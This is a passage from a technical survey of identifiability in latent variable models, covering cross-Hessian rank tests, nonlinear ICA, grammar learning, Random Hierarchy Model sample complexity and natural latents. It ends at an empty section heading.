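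Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models*, use the probability density *p*(*a*, *b*) of two groups of observed variables. The cross-Hessian is the table of second derivatives of log *p*, taken once with respect to a variable in *a* and once with respect to a variable in *b*. If the groups are independent, log *p* is a sum of a function of *a* and a function of *b*, so the whole table is zero. If latents *Z* separate the groups, it equals

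$$V_A(a)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid a, b)\,V_B(b)^{T},$$

provided that the derivatives of log *p*(*a* | *z*) and log *p*(*b* | *z*) are straight-line functions of *z* when the observed values are held fixed. The matrices *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> hold the slopes of those lines. The rank can't exceed the number of latents, and it equals the size of the smallest separating set if the observed values leave some uncertainty about every latent and both groups respond to every latent.

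The straight-line condition allows some nonlinear mechanisms, such as *x* = exp(*z* + noise) with Gaussian noise, which becomes linear after taking logarithms. But curvature can look like an extra latent. Suppose a single latent *z* produces two observed variables in each group, one equal to *z* plus Gaussian noise and the other to *z*<sup>2</sup> plus Gaussian noise. The cross-Hessian is then the covariance matrix of *z* and *z*<sup>2</sup> given the observations. This matrix has rank 2, so the test result is two latents when there is only one.

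The Jacobian method produces the same error here, because one noisy observation of *z* and one of *z*<sup>2</sup> can't be summarised by a single number without losing information about *z*. So each method replaces Kong and colleagues' invertibility assumption with a restriction on how the observed variables respond to the latents, and the data may not show whether that restriction holds.

Li and colleagues prove that small violations have a limited effect. If the observations confine the latents to a ball of radius δ, the bound on the error in the cross-Hessian shrinks at least as fast as δ<sup>3</sup>. For fixed slopes, the covariance in the formula shrinks like δ<sup>2</sup>, so the error matters less relative to the covariance as the observations become more informative. In practice, they have to estimate the density and its second derivatives, which is difficult for more than a few variables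 at a time. They also have to choose a cutoff below which singular values count as zero.

The test also recovers the graph of causal relations among latent variables, again up to Markov equivalence, when each observed variable has a single latent parent.

### Using changes over time

In Darmois's construction, each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Data whose distribution changes can be much more informative, even when the latents are Gaussian. Suppose a second group of pupils takes the four tests, and *V* has variance 4 in that group while *N* still has variance 1. *G* and *D*, which were independent in the first group, then have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Requiring the latents to be independent in both groups therefore rules out *G* and *D*.

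Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof that this also works for unrestricted smooth and invertible mixing. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> = *g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) be the function that recovers latent *i* from the observations. In group τ, let log *p*<sub>τ</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub>) be *b*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub>) + λ<sub>τ,i</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*<sub>i</sub>), where only the number λ<sub>τ,i</sub> differs between groups. The log density of the observations is the sum of these terms plus a correction for how the mixing stretches space. That correction is the same in every group, so subtracting the log density of group 0 removes it:

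$$\log p_\tau(x) - \log p_0(x) = \sum_i (\lambda_{\tau,i} - \lambda_{0,i})\,q_i(g_i(x)) + \text{constant}.$$

The left side comes from the data, and each further group gives another equation in the same unknown functions *q*<sub>i</sub>(*g*<sub>i</sub>(*x*)). If there are more groups than latents and the groups differ enough, these functions are the same in any two models that fit, up to a linear transformation that linear ICA can remove. If only the variances of Gaussian latents change, *q*<sub>i</sub> is the square, so the method recovers each latent's square but not its sign.

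The groups can be successive stretches of a recording, but the analyst has to know where each stretch begins and ends. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe theorems that instead use dependence between neighbouring time steps. If two latents are independent processes, the present value of one is independent of the other's past and future values as well as its present one, which rules out many false mixtures.

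A hierarchy that changes over time is harder to recover because noise enters at every level and hides the upper layers. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which each layer depends on its own previous value and on the current value of the layer above. Only the bottom layer affects the observations directly. In a weather record, for example, the bottom layer might represent daily variation, with monthly and seasonal variation above it.

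They prove that 2*L* + 1 consecutive observations can identify *L* latent layers, so seven time steps are enough for three layers. As with hidden Markov models, the first *L* observations, the middle one and the last *L* serve as three leaves. The eigenvector calculation replaces matrices with operators on functions. Each observation has as many numbers as one latent layer, so matching the size of all *L* layers together takes *L* observations on each side.

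This step recovers the layers only as one block, up to a one-to-one map. To separate them, Li and colleagues use the missing links in the graph, in particular the fact that a layer doesn't depend directly on the previous value of the layer above. If the distribution of the latents also changes enough with their past values, Li and colleagues can recover each layer and then each coordinate within it, again up to one-to-one maps.

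Unlike Kong and colleagues, they don't require the latents and the noise to be computable from the observations. Instead, they assume that different distributions of the latents always lead to different distributions of the later observations, and that the earlier and later observations are related in a similar way. They consider this easy to satisfy in practice. But the differences can be arbitrarily small, and the top layer affects the observations only through all the layers below it. Its influence could be too faint to detect in a realistic sample, as in deep trees with weak edges.

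### What each set of assumptions recovers

| Model class | Main assumptions | What is recovered | Up to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian latents, linear mixing | Latents have variance 1; noise known or absent | Weights | Any rotation |
| Independent non-Gaussian latents, linear mixing | Independent columns of weights; no Gaussian part in any latent | Weights and latents' distributions | Order, scale, sign and shift |
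| Independent latents, any smooth invertible mixing | Independent draws from one distribution | No particular latents | Almost any remixing |
| Same, with known groups | More groups than latents; enough variation between groups | Each latent | Order and a function of each latent, such as its square |
| Linear hierarchy, several parents | *k* + 1 pure children and *k* + 1 other neighbours for each set of *k* latents; rank faithfulness | Number of latents and graph | Markov equivalence |
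| Linear layers | Expansion; each layer at most a third as large as the one below | Weights and covariances of latents | Order and scale |
| Binary layers, known graph | Two pure children for each latent; other variables that distinguish all combinations | All probabilities | Names of the states |
| Nonlinear hierarchy | Two pure children for each latent; latents and noise computable from the observations | Graph and latents | One-to-one map of each latent vector |
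| Nonlinear hierarchy with strict layers | Two pure children for each latent; a summary of the observations as small as the set of latents | Graph | Names of the latents |
| Nonlinear, one latent parent for each observed variable | Straight-line derivatives; every latent affects both groups | Graph among the latents | Markov equivalence |
| Nonlinear time series with *L* layers | 2*L* + 1 consecutive observations; distinct effects of latents; enough change over time | Each coordinate of each layer | Order and a one-to-one map of each coordinate |

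## Grammars, where the tree differs from sentence to sentence

Most of the models above have a single hierarchy behind all the data, but in language the tree can change with each sentence. For example, "the dog barks" and "the dog in the garden barks" have different trees, and a listener hears only the words. The two sentences share a grammar, so the goal here is to recover the grammar.

The standard model is the probabilistic context-free grammar. It has a vocabulary of words, a set of hidden categories such as "noun phrase", and rules for replacing a category with a sequence of categories or words. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of each category's rules add up to one. Generation begins with a start category and applies rules until only words are left, and the rules used form the sentence's parse tree. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule for a category doesn't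 depend on what surrounds that category. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules, and the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of all the trees that produce it.

### The same sentences with different trees

Suppose a language has only two sentences, "this dog barks" with probability 0.6 and "these dogs bark" with probability 0.4. Here are two grammars for it, with *S* as the start category.

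| | Grammar A | Grammar B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for *S* | *S* → *P* barks (60%), *S* → *P*′ bark (40%) | *S* → this *Q* (60%), *S* → these *Q*′ (40%) |
| Other rules | *P* → this dog, *P*′ → these dogs | *Q* → dog barks, *Q*′ → dogs bark |
| Grouping | (this dog) barks | this (dog barks) |

Both grammars give both sentences the right probability, but they group the words differently. With three words, the two trees differ only in the position of the root, which no data can reveal in an unrestricted latent tree. Longer sentences have the same problem. If sentence length has a limit, a grammar with enough categories can produce any distribution of sentences by adding one word at a time from left to right, because a category can encode all the words so far.

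In *Learning Trees from Strings*, Clark (2013) distinguishes weak learning (finding a grammar that generates the right strings) from strong learning (finding one that also assigns the right trees). Strong learning is impossible for the full class of context-free grammars, because infinitely many structurally different grammars generate any given context-free language. It is possible only in a smaller class that contains one grammar for each language, ignoring differences in category names.

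### A numerical test of identifiability

Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, studied which restrictions make the probabilities of a grammar identifiable. In their models, all binary tree shapes for a sentence of a given length are equally likely. Kruskal's theorem doesn't directly apply when the tree varies, so they used a numerical test:

1. Pick random values for all the parameters.
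2. Compute the Jacobian, which here holds the derivative of each observed probability with respect to each parameter.
3. Check whether its rank equals the number of parameters.

If the rank is lower, one can move the parameters in some direction without changing any observed probability. Hsu and colleagues prove that the test gives the right answer with probability 1. A model that passes is identifiable in Zwiernik's sense, which allows finitely many solutions.

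General grammars failed for sentences of three, four and five words, even with the full distribution of sentences, and Hsu and colleagues believe that they fail at every length. One can see why by blending two categories. Suppose category *X* becomes the word "a" 80% of the time and category *Y* does so 30% of the time. Replace *X* with a new category *X*′ that behaves like *X* with probability 0.8 and like *Y* with probability 0.2, so that it becomes "a" 70% of the time. Then adjust the rules that produce these categories:

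| Pair of children | Old probability | New pair | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *XX* | 0.4 | *X*′*X*′ | 0.625 |
| *XY* | 0.1 | *X*′*Y* | 0 |
| *YX* | 0.1 | *YX*′ | 0 |
| *YY* | 0.4 | *YY* | 0.375 |

Both versions produce "a a" with probability 0.34, and their probabilities for the other three word pairs also match. If all the probabilities in a grammar are positive, any small enough blend of this kind gives another valid grammar with the same sentences, whatever their length, and each sentence keeps its probability under every tree shape. This ambiguity therefore affects the categories but not the groupings, whereas grammars A and B differ in their groupings.

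The blend works because a general grammar chooses both children of a category together. Hsu and colleagues also tested grammars that choose the left and right child independently given the parent. This restriction usually rules out the blend, because *X*′ would have to produce a mixture of two independent pairs, and such a mixture is usually not independent. These grammars passed the test with tables for all pairs of word positions when sentences had four or more words, but three-word sentences required information about three words at a time. The restriction is severe, because a category that can produce either "adjective, noun" or "noun, relative clause" must sometimes produce "adjective, relative clause" too.

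Dependency models, which link words directly without hidden categories, passed for sentences of three or more words. In one of these models, a word selects its dependents in the same way on either side, and either word in a two-word sentence is equally likely to be the head, so every two-word sentence is as likely as its reverse. With a vocabulary of eight words, the table of head–dependent pairs has 63 free numbers, but the observed table of two-word sentences has only 35, which is too few to determine the pairs.

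In the restricted models, each table of word pairs or triples is an average over tree shapes, and the weights are known because all shapes are equally likely. For some of these models, Hsu and colleagues can therefore solve for each shape's contribution and then estimate the model with the eigenvector calculation, as if the tree were fixed.

### Substitutable languages

Linguists have another reason to prefer grammar A. "This dog" also occurs in "we saw this dog", and the word "it" can replace the phrase in both places. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s that such substitutions reveal the structure of a language. But a sample can show only that two phrases share some contexts, and the grammar depends on whether they share all of them.

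*Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages* (Clark and Eyraud, 2007) considers languages that don't have this difficulty. A language is substitutable if any two strings that share one context share every context, where a context is everything to the left and right of the string in a grammatical sentence. English isn't substitutable, because "cold" and "Monday" can both follow "it is", but only "cold" can follow "it is very".

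Clark and Eyraud's algorithm receives only grammatical sentences, without probabilities. It links any two substrings that occur in the same context and makes each connected group of substrings a category. Then it adds a rule for every way of cutting a substring in two. For example, given the sentences "a" and "aa", it makes one category *S* with the rules *S* → *SS* and *S* → a, which generate every string of a's. Clark and Eyraud prove that for any substitutable context-free language, the algorithm eventually settles on a grammar that generates exactly that language. It runs in time polynomial in the sample size. *Identification of Substitutable Context-Free Languages over Infinite Alphabets from Positive Data* (Numaya, Hendrian and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to some languages with infinite vocabularies.

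This is weak learning, and the trees can depend on which sentences come first. One example is the language c, acb, aacbb and so on, with as many a's before the c as b's after it. The samples {c, acb} and {acb, aacbb} both lead to grammars that generate the correct strings, but the second grammar is larger and allows more trees for aacbb.

Clark turned this into a strong learning algorithm by choosing one standard grammar for each language. He groups strings that have the same contexts into classes, and calls a class prime if it isn't the result of joining the strings of two other classes. In the example, the three primes are the class containing only a, the class containing only b, and the whole language. The class containing only aa is not prime, because it is a followed by a. For substitutable languages with finitely many primes, every class splits into primes in exactly one way, much as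 whole numbers do. The standard grammar has one category for each prime and leaves out rules that shorter ones can replace. For the example, the rules are *S* → c and *S* → a*S*b.

Clark's algorithm converges to this grammar whatever the order of the sentences. But if the process that made the sentences grouped them as a(*S*b), the algorithm would still return the three-way split. The class excludes the other grouping, so the algorithm needs no evidence from the strings to rule it out.

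A later theorem covers probabilistic grammars and doesn't need substitutability. Clark (2021), in *Beyond Chomsky normal form*, proves that two grammars with the same distribution of strings have the same rules and probabilities, up to renaming, if both meet four conditions:

- Every category except the start category has an anchor, a word that no other category directly produces.
- No grammar with anchors generates the same language with fewer categories.
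- The grammar contains every rule that fits the language, except those that a combination of other rules makes redundant.
- Every rule has some sentence that the grammar can't produce without using the rule at that place.

Anchors prevent the blending of categories, because a blend of *X* and *Y* would also produce *Y*'s anchor, leaving *Y* without a word of its own. They also make the rule probabilities measurable. Suppose category *A* has anchor a, category *B* has anchor b, and a rule replaces *A* with *B*. For each context, Clark divides the share of b's occurrences that fall in that context by the share of a's occurrences that do. The smallest ratio is the rule's weight, from which he can compute its probability. The ratio can be larger in other contexts because other rules may also put b there. He gives an efficient algorithm whose estimates converge to the true grammar, but convergence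 alone doesn't establish how many sentences a deep hierarchy needs.

### Random rules on a fixed tree

Fixing the tree and randomising the rules makes sample complexity easier to study. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model. Every symbol above the bottom level has *s* children, and the tree has *L* levels of rules, so every sentence has *s*<sup>L</sup> words. Each level has its own vocabulary of *v* symbols. Each symbol has *m* equally likely expansions, drawn at random when the grammar is set up. No two symbols share an expansion, so a group of *s* neighbouring symbols has only one possible parent.

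Synonyms are expansions of the same parent symbol. Given the parent, the rest of the sentence is independent of which synonym was used, so synonyms have identical correlations with everything outside their group. One can therefore find synonyms by comparing these correlations. In a toy grammar of four-syllable sentences, for example, each sentence is *XY* or *YX*, *X* becomes "da ki" or "ki mo", and *Y* becomes "mo mo" or "da da", with both options equally likely in each case.

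| First two syllables | Third is "da" | Third is "ki" | Third is "mo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| da ki | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| ki mo | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| mo mo | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| da da | 50% | 50% | 0% |

"Da ki" and "ki mo" have the same row, so they have the same parent, even though they share no syllable in the same position. After replacing each pair with its parent, one can repeat the procedure at the next level up.

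Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to predict a sentence's root symbol from labelled examples. Networks with enough layers needed about *n*<sub>c</sub>*m*<sup>L</sup> examples, where *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of root symbols. At about the same sample size, exchanging synonyms stopped affecting their hidden layers. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a sizeable fraction of all possible sentences. With eight symbols per level, eight expansions per symbol, two children per expansion and three levels, the formula for deep networks gives about 4,100 examples, out of 16.8 million possible sentences.

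The factor *m*<sup>L</sup> arises because the correlation between a group of words and the root gets weaker with every level between them. Averaging over *m* expansions at each level multiplies the number of examples needed by *m*. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves the same scaling for a deep network trained by gradient descent.

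### Letting the tree vary

When the tree is fixed, the learner knows which words belong together. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars where the learner isn't told this. Each symbol has *m*<sub>2</sub> expansions into two symbols and *m*<sub>3</sub> into three. With three levels, sentences have between 8 and 27 words. With six levels, if two-way and three-way expansions are equally likely, a typical sentence has about 244 words and about 10<sup>38</sup> possible tree shapes.

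A grammar can group the same words in several ways. If one symbol expands to "abc" and another to "ab", the learner can't tell from these three words alone whether c belongs with a and b. If enough of the possible pairs and triples are grammatical, even a whole sentence can have several parse trees with different roots.

The training data again include the correct root symbol for each sentence. Parley and colleagues give an algorithm that uses these labels to infer the rules from the bottom up:

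1. For every pair of words, compute how its appearance side by side anywhere in a sentence covaries with each root symbol. This gives a list of *v* numbers for each pair.
2. Discard pairs whose numbers are all close to zero. In a large vocabulary, the remaining pairs are the true two-word expansions.
3. Group pairs whose lists are proportional. Each group is a set of synonyms and becomes a symbol of the next level.
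4. Compute the same lists for triples, and subtract the part that comes from a true pair inside the triple. Assign each triple that still has a strong signal to the group whose list it matches best.
5. Mark every stretch of words that the inferred rules could have produced from a single symbol, and repeat the procedure with neighbouring stretches in place of neighbouring words.

Some marked stretches are accidental, but their contribution to the covariances becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows. Parley and colleagues prove that, with exact covariances and a large enough vocabulary, the algorithm recovers the rules with high probability over the random choice of grammar. At the top level, the algorithm uses only combinations that cover the whole sentence.

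They then calculate how many sentences make the weakest of these covariances detectable. If *p*<sub>2</sub> is the probability of branching in two, the number is proportional to

$$P^* = \Big(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\Big)^{L-1} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}.$$

If each level has 16 symbols, a quarter of all pairs and triples are grammatical, and the branchings are equally likely, then *m*<sub>2</sub> = 4 and *m*<sub>3</sub> = 64. For three levels, the formula gives about a million sentences, up to a constant factor. A fourth level multiplies this number by 32 and makes the typical sentence 2.5 times as long. The number of sentences needed therefore grows as a power of sentence length, roughly the fourth power here, even though the number of possible trees grows exponentially.

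For neural networks, the formula is a conjecture. Parley and colleagues tested it by training convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the sentence, on grammars with increasing vocabularies. According to the formula, doubling the vocabulary should quadruple the number of sentences needed when few pairs and triples are grammatical, and multiply it by 32 when a quarter are grammatical and the grammar has three levels. In both cases, dividing the number of sentences by the formula's prediction made the learning curves for different vocabularies coincide. When 60% or 80% were grammatical and the grammar had two levels, some sentences had several possible roots, and the networks' error fell to the minimum that this ambiguity allows.

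Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, followed the same scaling for two and three levels, but the reported comparison covers only the case with few grammatical pairs and triples. The constant factor in this scaling differed between architectures. With three levels, a network with separate built-in filters for pairs and triples needed far fewer sentences than the transformer, and the convolutional network needed a number in between.

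### Learning without labels

Language models learn by predicting words from other words, without a label for the root of each sentence. Parley and colleagues leave this case open for varying trees. They expect the useful signal to be the correlation between the last word and pairs or triples of words further back. More data would then reveal correlations over longer distances, and so higher levels of the tree.

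More is known about the case where the tree is fixed. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) summarises earlier work in which networks predicted missing words. Recovering the first hidden level takes about *vm*<sup>3</sup> sentences, and each further level takes *m* times as many as the one before, so recovering every level below the root takes about *vm*<sup>L+1</sup>. The number grows because the network has to detect correlations between single words and ever more distant hidden symbols.

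Korchinski and colleagues show that the cost stops rising if the learner predicts its own inferred symbols instead of words. Their algorithm, iterative latent clustering, extends the calculation with the syllables:

1. For each group of *s* sibling symbols, estimate the distribution of one symbol in a neighbouring group that has the same grandparent.
2. Sort the groups into *v* clusters with similar distributions.
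3. Replace each group in every sentence by the name of its cluster.
4. Repeat on the shorter sequences.

The number of sentences needed can be estimated from the sampling error. There are *vm* grammatical groups at each level, all about equally common, so *P* sentences contain about *P*/(*vm*) examples of each at a given position. The typical error in an estimated distribution is then about the square root of *vm*/*P*. Distributions for different parents differ by about 1/*m*, so the error is small enough to tell them apart once *P* exceeds *vm* × *m*<sup>2</sup> = *vm*<sup>3</sup>. The same calculation applies at every level, because the inferred symbols replace the words.

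Korchinski and colleagues prove that this many sentences, up to a constant and logarithmic factors, are enough to recover all the rules and hidden symbols below the root with high probability, except for the symbols' names. They assume that the groups are about equally common, that different parents have sufficiently different distributions, and that the clustering step tolerates small errors. A partly heuristic calculation supports the second assumption for random rules with a large vocabulary.

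For 16 symbols per level, eight expansions each and five levels, the formulas compare as follows, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the learner predicts | Sentences needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The root, from labels | *vm*<sup>L</sup> | 524,288 |
| Missing words | *vm*<sup>L+1</sup> | 4,194,304 |
| Its own inferred symbols | *vm*<sup>3</sup> | 8,192 |

Mossel's method for balanced phylogenies also treats inferred ancestors as new leaves, but the inferred ancestors remain noisy. Here each group has only one possible parent, so if the clusters are correct, the inferred symbols contain no errors.

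The experiments agree with the theory. When Korchinski and colleagues varied *m*, the number of sentences their algorithm needed grew as *m* to the power 3.1 ± 0.3. A neural network with a prediction and clustering module for each level gave an exponent of 2.9, and its data requirement didn't change between three and seven levels. They also tested data2vec, an existing method in which a network receives a partly masked input and predicts the internal activity of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives the whole input. On a grammar with four levels, its exponent was 2.8, while networks trained to predict masked words had an exponent of 5, in line with the word-level formula. They attribute data2vec's lower exponent to its learning one level at a time, with each new level then becoming part of what it has to predict.

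The root symbol cannot be recovered without labels. All root symbols are equally likely, and so are their expansions, so the top-level groups all have the same probability. There is also nothing outside these groups to correlate them with. Once the lower levels are known, about *vm* labelled sentences are enough to sort the groups by root.

The theorem also applies only to recovering the categories when the tree, meaning the grouping of words, is already known. It doesn't settle whether one can recover the tree itself from unlabelled sentences about as efficiently.

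### Rules that leave no correlations

If every possible group of symbols is grammatical, all strings of the right length are equally likely, whichever higher-level symbol each group belongs to. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026) describes this as the case where the hierarchy puts no constraint on the visible strings. Unlabelled sentences then contain no information about the rules. Labels can still reveal the rules, because random rules make some words more common under one root than under another.

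Specially chosen rules can remove even that signal. Suppose each level has the symbols 0, 1 and 2, with these expansions:

- 0 → 000, 111 or 222
- 1 → 012, 120 or 201
- 2 → 021, 102 or 210

Only nine of the 27 possible triples are grammatical, and each has a single parent. But for any parent, each child is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so a single symbol carries no information about its parent. Iterative latent clustering therefore can't separate the nine triples with any amount of data, because the distribution of a neighbouring symbol is the same given any of them. Using the whole neighbouring triple doesn't help either, since any two of the three parents are independent and a pattern appears only when all three triples are considered together.

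When learning from labels, one needs at least two children to learn anything about a parent, at least two of each child's own children to learn anything about that child, and so on. In a tree with *L* levels, any group of fewer than 2<sup>L</sup> words is therefore independent of the root. With five levels, a group needs at least 32 of the 243 words, and 32 words can take 3<sup>32</sup>, or almost two million billion, combinations of values. The complete sentence still determines the root exactly, but a method that builds the hierarchy from correlations between small groups of words and the label has no correlations to use.

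Parley and colleagues report that rules tuned in this way make learning "virtually impossible in high dimension". Their own results and those of Korchinski and colleagues are for typical random rules. These rules leave detectable correlations at every level if some groups are ungrammatical or the root is labelled.

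## When models that predict alike must share their hidden variables

The theorems so far mostly assume that some true hierarchy produced the data. We can also compare two models with each other without that assumption. Suppose two people make the same predictions but explain them with different latent variables. One person's latents may have no counterpart in the other's, because theories can agree on every observation and still differ completely in their internal structure, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out which latents are guaranteed to have a counterpart.

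### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probability model of two observables, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, each of which may consist of many measurements. The models give the same joint distribution of *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but each has its own latent variable.

A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known. In a latent tree, a hidden parent mediates between its children. Wentworth and Lorell require both Alice's latent and Bob's to mediate, so each must account for all the dependence between the two observables.

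A variable *R* is redundant if each observable alone determines it, that is, if *R* = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) for some functions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its photograph if each patch alone shows the colour.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are the microscopic states of two regions some distance apart. We can work out the temperature from either region alone, to a very good approximation. Once we know the temperature, we can learn practically nothing more about one region from the positions and speeds of the molecules in the other.

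### A mediator determines everything redundant

Let Λ be any mediator and *R* any redundant variable. Given a value λ of the mediator, *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are independent, because *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are. But they are also always equal, since both are *R*. For any value *r*, it follows that

$$P(R=r \mid \lambda) = P\big(f_1(X_1)=r,\; f_2(X_2)=r \mid \lambda\big) = P(R=r \mid \lambda)^2.$$

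Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so λ leaves no uncertainty about *R*.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and because Bob's latent is a mediator, it determines hers. Bob's may contain much more information. He could use Suppes and Zanotti's hidden variable, which has one state for each possible joint outcome, and Alice's latent would still be a function of it. To translate a value of Bob's latent into a value of Alice's, one can in principle generate an example of *X*<sub>1</sub> from his model given that value and apply *f*<sub>1</sub>, which gives the same answer for every example.

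Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob is free to use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent, because once *X*<sub>1</sub> is known it no longer varies, which makes it trivially independent of *X*<sub>2</sub>. If Bob's latent must determine Alice's whatever he chooses, hers has to be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Bob could equally choose *X*<sub>2</sub>, so hers has to be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> as well. It is therefore redundant, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is natural. (Without that assumption, Alice could use a constant, which any latent determines but which explains nothing.)

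So a natural latent contains the least information of any mediator and the most of any redundant variable. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each determines the other.

With three or more observables, *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is no longer a mediator, because the others may still depend on one another given *X*<sub>1</sub>. But all the observables except one do mediate, so Alice's latent must be recoverable after leaving out any single observable. In the exact case, this weaker redundancy is also enough for Bob's latent to determine Alice's. Given Bob's latent, the observables vary independently, and changing one at a time never changes Alice's latent, so no combination of changes can either.

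The condition is so strict because Bob is free to choose his latent variable. In the general Markov model, every variable has the same number of states, and under that restriction three leaves can identify a hidden variable that can't be recovered from any of them.

### Two batches of coin flips

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem needs to tolerate errors. The entropy *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about *R* in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin flip. *H*(*R* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *X* is known, and it is zero exactly when *X* determines *R*. The mutual information *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) is the number of bits that knowing *X*<sub>1</sub> removes from the uncertainty about *X*<sub>2</sub> if Λ is already known. It is zero exactly when Λ mediates. The approximate theorem is

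$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(R \mid X_1) + H(R \mid X_2).$$

It follows from two steps. First, the uncertainty about *R* given Λ is at most *H*(*R* | *X*<sub>1</sub>) plus *I*(*R*; *X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ). Second, *I*(*R*; *X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) exceeds *I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) by at most *H*(*R* | *X*<sub>2</sub>), which is small because *X*<sub>2</sub> nearly determines *R*.

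Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same median.

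The first batch determines its own median, but the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips give the bias to within roughly 0.03 in either direction, so for about 6% of coins the second batch leaves the median of the first close to 50/50.

Wentworth and Lorell use 0.058 as the redundancy error for both batches and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch has no error, so the inequality above gives a bound of 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.041 bits, so this bound is fairly close.

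The median is not a natural latent, however, because it is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. A finer summary of the first batch accounts for more, but the second batch is then less likely to agree with it. The table shows approximate errors for summaries that divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and record which interval contains the first batch's share of heads.

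| Intervals | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

More flips don't help. Four times as many flips allow twice as many intervals, but both errors stay about the same. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between two halves of a long series of rolls. The two halves do give nearly the same estimate, but with this kind of rounding the approximation remains rough when measured in bits.

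Hidden variables with a few distinct states behave much better. Suppose a yes-or-no variable has 50 leaves, each of which matches it with probability 0.8, and we treat two groups of 25 leaves as the observables. The hidden variable mediates exactly between the groups. The majority in a group is wrong only about 0.04% of the time, so each group leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the hidden variable. Wentworth and Lorell generally recommend such grouping because their error bounds get worse as the number of separate observables grows.

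### Agreement, division and existence

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables, and even a slight disagreement can matter. Suppose Alice is certain that *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are copies of the same random 1,000-bit string. Bob thinks this is 99% likely, and otherwise expects two unrelated strings. If Alice is right, each observation favours her model by only 0.0145 bits, so it takes hundreds of observations to tell the models apart. Bob's latent contains the string if it is shared, and otherwise records only that the strings are unrelated. In his model, this latent mediates exactly, but it leaves an average of 10 bits of *X*<sub>1</sub> undetermined (1% of 1,000).

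Alice and Bob must also divide the world into observables in the same way. For example, a record might contain four random bits, where the first two are always equal and the rest are independent. If Alice groups the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth, the repeated bit is a natural latent over her two observables. If Bob groups the first two bits together and the last two together, his observables are independent, so a constant is the only natural latent and nothing in his model has to correspond to the repeated bit.

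The remaining premise is that a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> obey a constraint of the form *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) and are independent given its value. If every combination of values is possible, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> must be constant, so dependent observables have no natural latent. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.48, or any other correlation except 0, 1 and −1, therefore have none. Neither do dependent leaves of a tree whose transition probabilities are all positive. In the medical example, Chang's theorem identifies the illness from three tests, but no single test determines it, so it is not a natural latent.

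Approximate natural latents are more common, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest where to look for them. In a random process, for example, one part of the state may rarely change while the rest soon becomes independent of its past. The slow part is then an approximate natural latent between the states at two distant times. But in a deep latent tree, a remote ancestor's state can remain uncertain even given a million leaves, and then no grouping of the leaves makes that state redundant.

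### Latents for every set of variables

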